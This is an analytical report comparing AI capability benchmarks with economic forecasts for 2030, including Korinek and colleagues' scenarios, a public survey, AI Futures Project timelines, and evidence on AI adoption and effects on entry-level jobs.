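GDPval supports the MIT study's conclusion that models can do a large share of well-specified office tasks. GDPval sets a higher standard and scores on it have risen faster, which makes a success rate above 90% at minimally sufficient quality by 2030 easier to believe for this kind of work. But both tests put the full context into the request, so their agreement can't show that models would do as well when the context is missing.

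The Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence about text-based tasks, because much of it consists of images, sound and 3D models. AI could have a low automation rate on the index and still have a high success rate on emails and schedules. It would be a mistake to treat the 15.8% or the 41.3% as the true value of the MIT figure, or to treat the MIT figure as the share of freelance projects that AI can deliver. The index does show that a good answer can fall far short of a finished product, and that this gap can shrink quickly when agents get better models and tools.

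Of the three tests, Epoch's is the most relevant to a firm that wants to hand a whole piece of research or writing to AI. It is also the smallest, and its results can't be used to estimate what percentage of text-based work in general AI could complete.

These results don't directly confirm or refute the MIT projection, because they cover different tasks and work that fails one test might pass another. The MIT equation predicts that a frontier model of November 2026 will succeed on 76% of tasks that take 11.5 hours. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects with that median length, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, because no MIT rater has scored those projects and most of them aren't text-based.

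Researchers could connect GDPval to the MIT study at moderate cost by using GDPval's 220 public tasks. Experts could compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and also score each piece on the MIT study's nine-point scale. The scores would show how often the losing work is usable, how often the winning work is not, and how often professionals reach a 7. Repeating this with only the tasks that need a plain written answer would show how much other file formats affect the results.

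## Other forecasts for 2030, and the gap between ability and use

Tests like these measure what AI can do when somebody gives it a task. Many forecasts for 2030 are about how much work people will give to AI, or how much they will stop doing themselves. Suppose a company writes 100 reports a month. AI could write 90 of them acceptably, the staff use it for 40, and it writes 25 of those entirely. A headline could give 90%, 40% or 25% as the share of reports that AI writes. If reports then become cheaper and the company orders 130 a month, its staff may write about as many as they did before using AI.

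The MIT projection is a forecast of ability. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a forecast about jobs, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). A year later, he described automation more as a multiplier of output and cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper to produce. Forecasts of use are rarer, but economists at Anthropic have built a model that connects ability, use and jobs.

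### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, divide American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who make up 62.4% of employees, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, such as electricians, does work that AI doesn't directly affect in the model. The amount of work that AI takes part in is then

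share of all work done with AI = *m* × *d*

where *m* is the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by pay, and *d* is the share of occasions on which people use AI for them.

In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can do 30% of all tasks by the start of 2030 and people use it on 40% of occasions, so AI takes part in 12% of all work. It makes that work about 57% more productive, which is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour earns 60% of national income, so productivity across the economy rises by roughly

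0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. Output rises by more, 8.3%, because firms also invest in the computers and other equipment that do the automated work.

The model then tracks workers month by month. As AI takes over tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers at current pay. Pay adjusts slowly, so firms lay some workers off. Other occupations are hiring, because a richer economy needs more of what they produce, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Unemployment therefore depends on how many people have to switch occupations and how hard switching is.

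| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Occasions on which people use it (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
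| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The figures for cognitive work are the shares of all work divided by 62.4%, so two summaries of the same scenario can give quite different numbers. For the extreme case, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work, while Korinek and colleagues write that it performs almost half of today's cognitive work.

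In that scenario, AI does about 43% of cognitive work without a person, but cognitive employment falls by only half as much. The larger economy needs more of the cognitive work that AI doesn't do, and lower pay makes people cheaper to employ. A forecast of the share of work AI automates is therefore a poor guide to the share of jobs lost.

The results for workers also depend on assumptions that have little to do with AI. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, cognitive pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Average pay across all workers in this scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI, but it would be 9.2% lower if investment in new equipment responded only a third as strongly to higher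 returns.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. They chose the 2030 values of *m* and *d* to cover a wide range of published views, so the model can't show which values are likely. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion web page, explains that the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption. Among economists who reviewed a draft, some considered the extreme case a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

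### How high success rates fit with limited use

In the extreme scenario, AI can do 80% of cognitive work, but people use it for only 60% of that work, so it does 48% of the total. This limited use helps explain why the 48% is so much lower than the 88–97% success rate on text-based tasks.

The remaining difference between 80% and the MIT range doesn't mean much, because the percentages have different bases. The MIT figure is an average over tasks that fit into a written prompt. Korinek and colleagues count all the work of cognitive occupations, including a nurse's work at the bedside. (Their 62.4% is also unrelated to the 62.6% of O\*NET tasks that passed the MIT study's screen. One is a share of employees and the other a share of tasks, and the similarity is a coincidence.)

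The same multiplication applies to the MIT projection. A success rate of 93% on text-based tasks corresponds to about 58% of all O\*NET tasks, by the rough calculation that counts every task equally. If people used AI 60% of the time on those tasks, it would take part in about 35% of all work. If they used it 10% of the time, which is the model's estimate for mid-2026, that share would be about 6%. So even if the MIT projection is exactly right, the economy of 2030 could resemble either the extreme scenario or the modest one, depending on how often people use AI.

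The model sets *m*, its measure of ability, at 14% for mid-2026, but this figure really measures use, because it is based on how much of each occupation's working time goes to tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude significantly. By the MIT equation, frontier models of July 2025 succeeded on 69% of text-based tasks of median length, or roughly 43% of all O\*NET tasks. So *m* already includes part of the gap between ability and use. This doesn't affect the economic results, which depend only on the product of *m* and *d*.

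### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows the answers for four of the tasks.

| Task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| A working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
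| A small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

Respondents also forecast how much people will use AI at work in 2030, as a share of the tasks it can do. The median answer was 40%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 22% to 61%. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers converted into 44% of all work. Multiplying 44% by 40% gives about 18% of all work done with AI, which falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios.

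However, the respondents expected AI to replace the worker in only about half of its uses, which limits the economic effect. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median gain in output was 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 3% to 19%.

These numbers are better evidence of what people expect than of what will happen. Almost half the respondents did not think AI could already write routine business emails as well as a professional, which suggests many had little experience with current models. Converting results for eight tasks into a share of all work also depends heavily on which tasks the researchers picked. The economic results come only from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The others, more than two-thirds of the sample, were unsure about at least one.

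### The AI Futures Project's faster forecasts

The best-known forecast of much faster progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they also gave some weight to much later dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that progress would be even faster.

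The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its dates several times. Its forecasts use a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

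In August the AI Futures Project published a simple way to calculate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed, and that this gain was doubling every five months. The Automated Coder would correspond to a speed 20 times normal, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

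Extrapolating METR's time horizons or the revenue of AI companies gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is limited support because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and the project acknowledges that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Estimates of the present speed-up from AI also vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey, while a METR study measured a speed-up of only 4–20%, which METR thought was probably too low. Another member of the project, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%.

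In November, the forecasts shifted toward much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

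The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

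If METR is right, a large update makes sense, because AI that speeds up AI research could speed up its own improvement. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and its estimate covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues' methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. Automating all white-collar work would require further progress, since an AI could be excellent at designing training methods but poor at negotiating with a client.

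The disagreement with the MIT projection should become visible soon. If the MIT trend holds, frontier models in January 2028 will succeed on about 86% of text-based tasks of median length. If there is AI by then that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, almost all of its failures in such a study should come from defective prompts or from raters who reject good work.

Mertens and colleagues conclude from their slower trend that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond to labour market disruption. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments would have most of that time only if adoption were slow.

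### Why people don't use everything AI can do

At work, somebody has to collect the information that the MIT study put in its prompts, check the answer, and redo the work if it fails. On average, then,

time with AI = *C* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*T*

where *C* is the time to collect and write down the context, *V* is the time to check the answer, *p* is the success rate and *T* is the time a person would need to do the task without AI.

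Suppose a task takes a person 165 minutes, the median in the MIT study, and that giving the AI context takes an hour and checking its answer takes half an hour. (The last two figures are invented.) At the July 2025 success rate of 69%, the task takes 141 minutes with AI, a saving of 15%. At 93%, it takes 102 minutes, a saving of 38%, and the worker still spends 90 of those minutes on context and checking. The formula understates the savings in one respect, since workers can repair many failed answers instead of starting again.

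For short tasks, the time spent giving a model context can cancel out the time it saves. The restaurant bill takes a waiter about five minutes. If typing in the prices, the tax rates and who ate what takes four minutes, and checking the result takes one, even a model that never made a mistake would save no time. A payment system that already holds the orders would avoid the typing, but somebody would have to connect the model to it.

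That connection is a fixed cost, which favours large firms. If fitting AI to a task costs $50,000 and each use saves $10 of a worker's time, the firm has to use it 5,000 times to break even. A firm that does the task 20,000 times a year breaks even in three months, while one that does it 500 times a year needs ten years. Low wages slow adoption for the same reason. At half the hourly pay, each use saves half as much, so the firm needs twice as many uses to break even. US Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues cite fit this pattern. In late 2025, the 18% of American firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it.

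People remain responsible for mistakes even as models improve. A lawyer who approves a contract may be liable for it whether a colleague or a model drafted it, and may therefore read every clause even if only one draft in a hundred has a serious error. To save reading time as well as drafting time, the firm would need evidence that the model is reliable on its kind of contract, or an insurer or supplier willing to bear the loss from errors.

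Jobs also combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse. AI might record vital signs and order supplies by itself, and help to draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. Even if AI did half of the nurse's tasks, the hospital would still need a nurse on the ward, who might spend the time saved talking to patients.

The nurse's pay then depends on which tasks AI automates. Korinek and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by the economist David Autor and MIT FutureTech's Neil Thompson, who conclude that automating the tasks that require little expertise makes the remaining job more expert and better paid, and that automating the expert tasks does the opposite. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model, where everyone in a group earns the same.

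Whether these obstacles will last is a key disagreement between people who forecast slow economic effects from AI and those who forecast fast ones. An AI that could join a company like a remote employee, find the right files and ask colleagues what they meant would do much of the work of collecting context and adapting to the firm. Those two obstacles would then shrink as ability rose, and use could catch up quickly. The models that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's tasks had to gather context in this way, and none met the standard for an employee, so both obstacles remain in late 2026. Liability and physical tasks would still be obstacles even with a much better model.

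### How much people use AI now

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) introduces two survey-based indexes that track AI use by occupation and by task, and concludes that adoption at work is widespread but shallow. Korinek and colleagues similarly note that firms with AI use it for few tasks, and only some of the time. They therefore set *d* at 10% for mid-2026, well below the share of firms that use AI. With *m* at 14%, AI takes part in only about 1.4% of all work.

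Programmers adopted AI early, but they still use it for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Jauns.lv's *2027 год может стать поворотным моментом на рынке труда*, a Latvian news article in Russian, describes a March 2026 Anthropic study which found that AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, while observed use covered 33%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the study relied on data from Claude and many people use other assistants. The 94% is also an estimate of exposure rather than a measured success rate.

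The 1.4% starting point is also conservative, because the data behind *m* date from late 2025, tasks with little Claude use count as zero, and uses where Claude only assists a person count half. But even if the true figure were three times as high, AI would be taking part in about 4% of work, the level the modest scenario reaches in 2030. To reach the extreme scenario from 1.4%, use would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months.

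### Effects on jobs so far

The clearest signs that AI is affecting employment are among young people. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab figures cited in Dagens PS's *Lista*, a Swedish news article. Anthropic (2026) similarly notes in a policy document that employment growth has been weaker for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations.

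AI is a plausible cause of the fall, since beginners often get the short, well-specified tasks that models do best. But software development is among the affected occupations, and technology companies also hire fewer beginners when business is slow or after they have hired too many. The fall alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It also concerns a small part of the workforce, and is weak evidence about whether experienced workers will lose their jobs.

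Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the overall labour market as relatively muted, even though AI use has grown rapidly. They point out that AI's economic effects could stay small or the economy could be at the start of a much larger change, and that the evidence fits both possibilities. Their scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026 and barely differ before the end of 2027, so employment figures from late 2026 can't show which one the economy is following.
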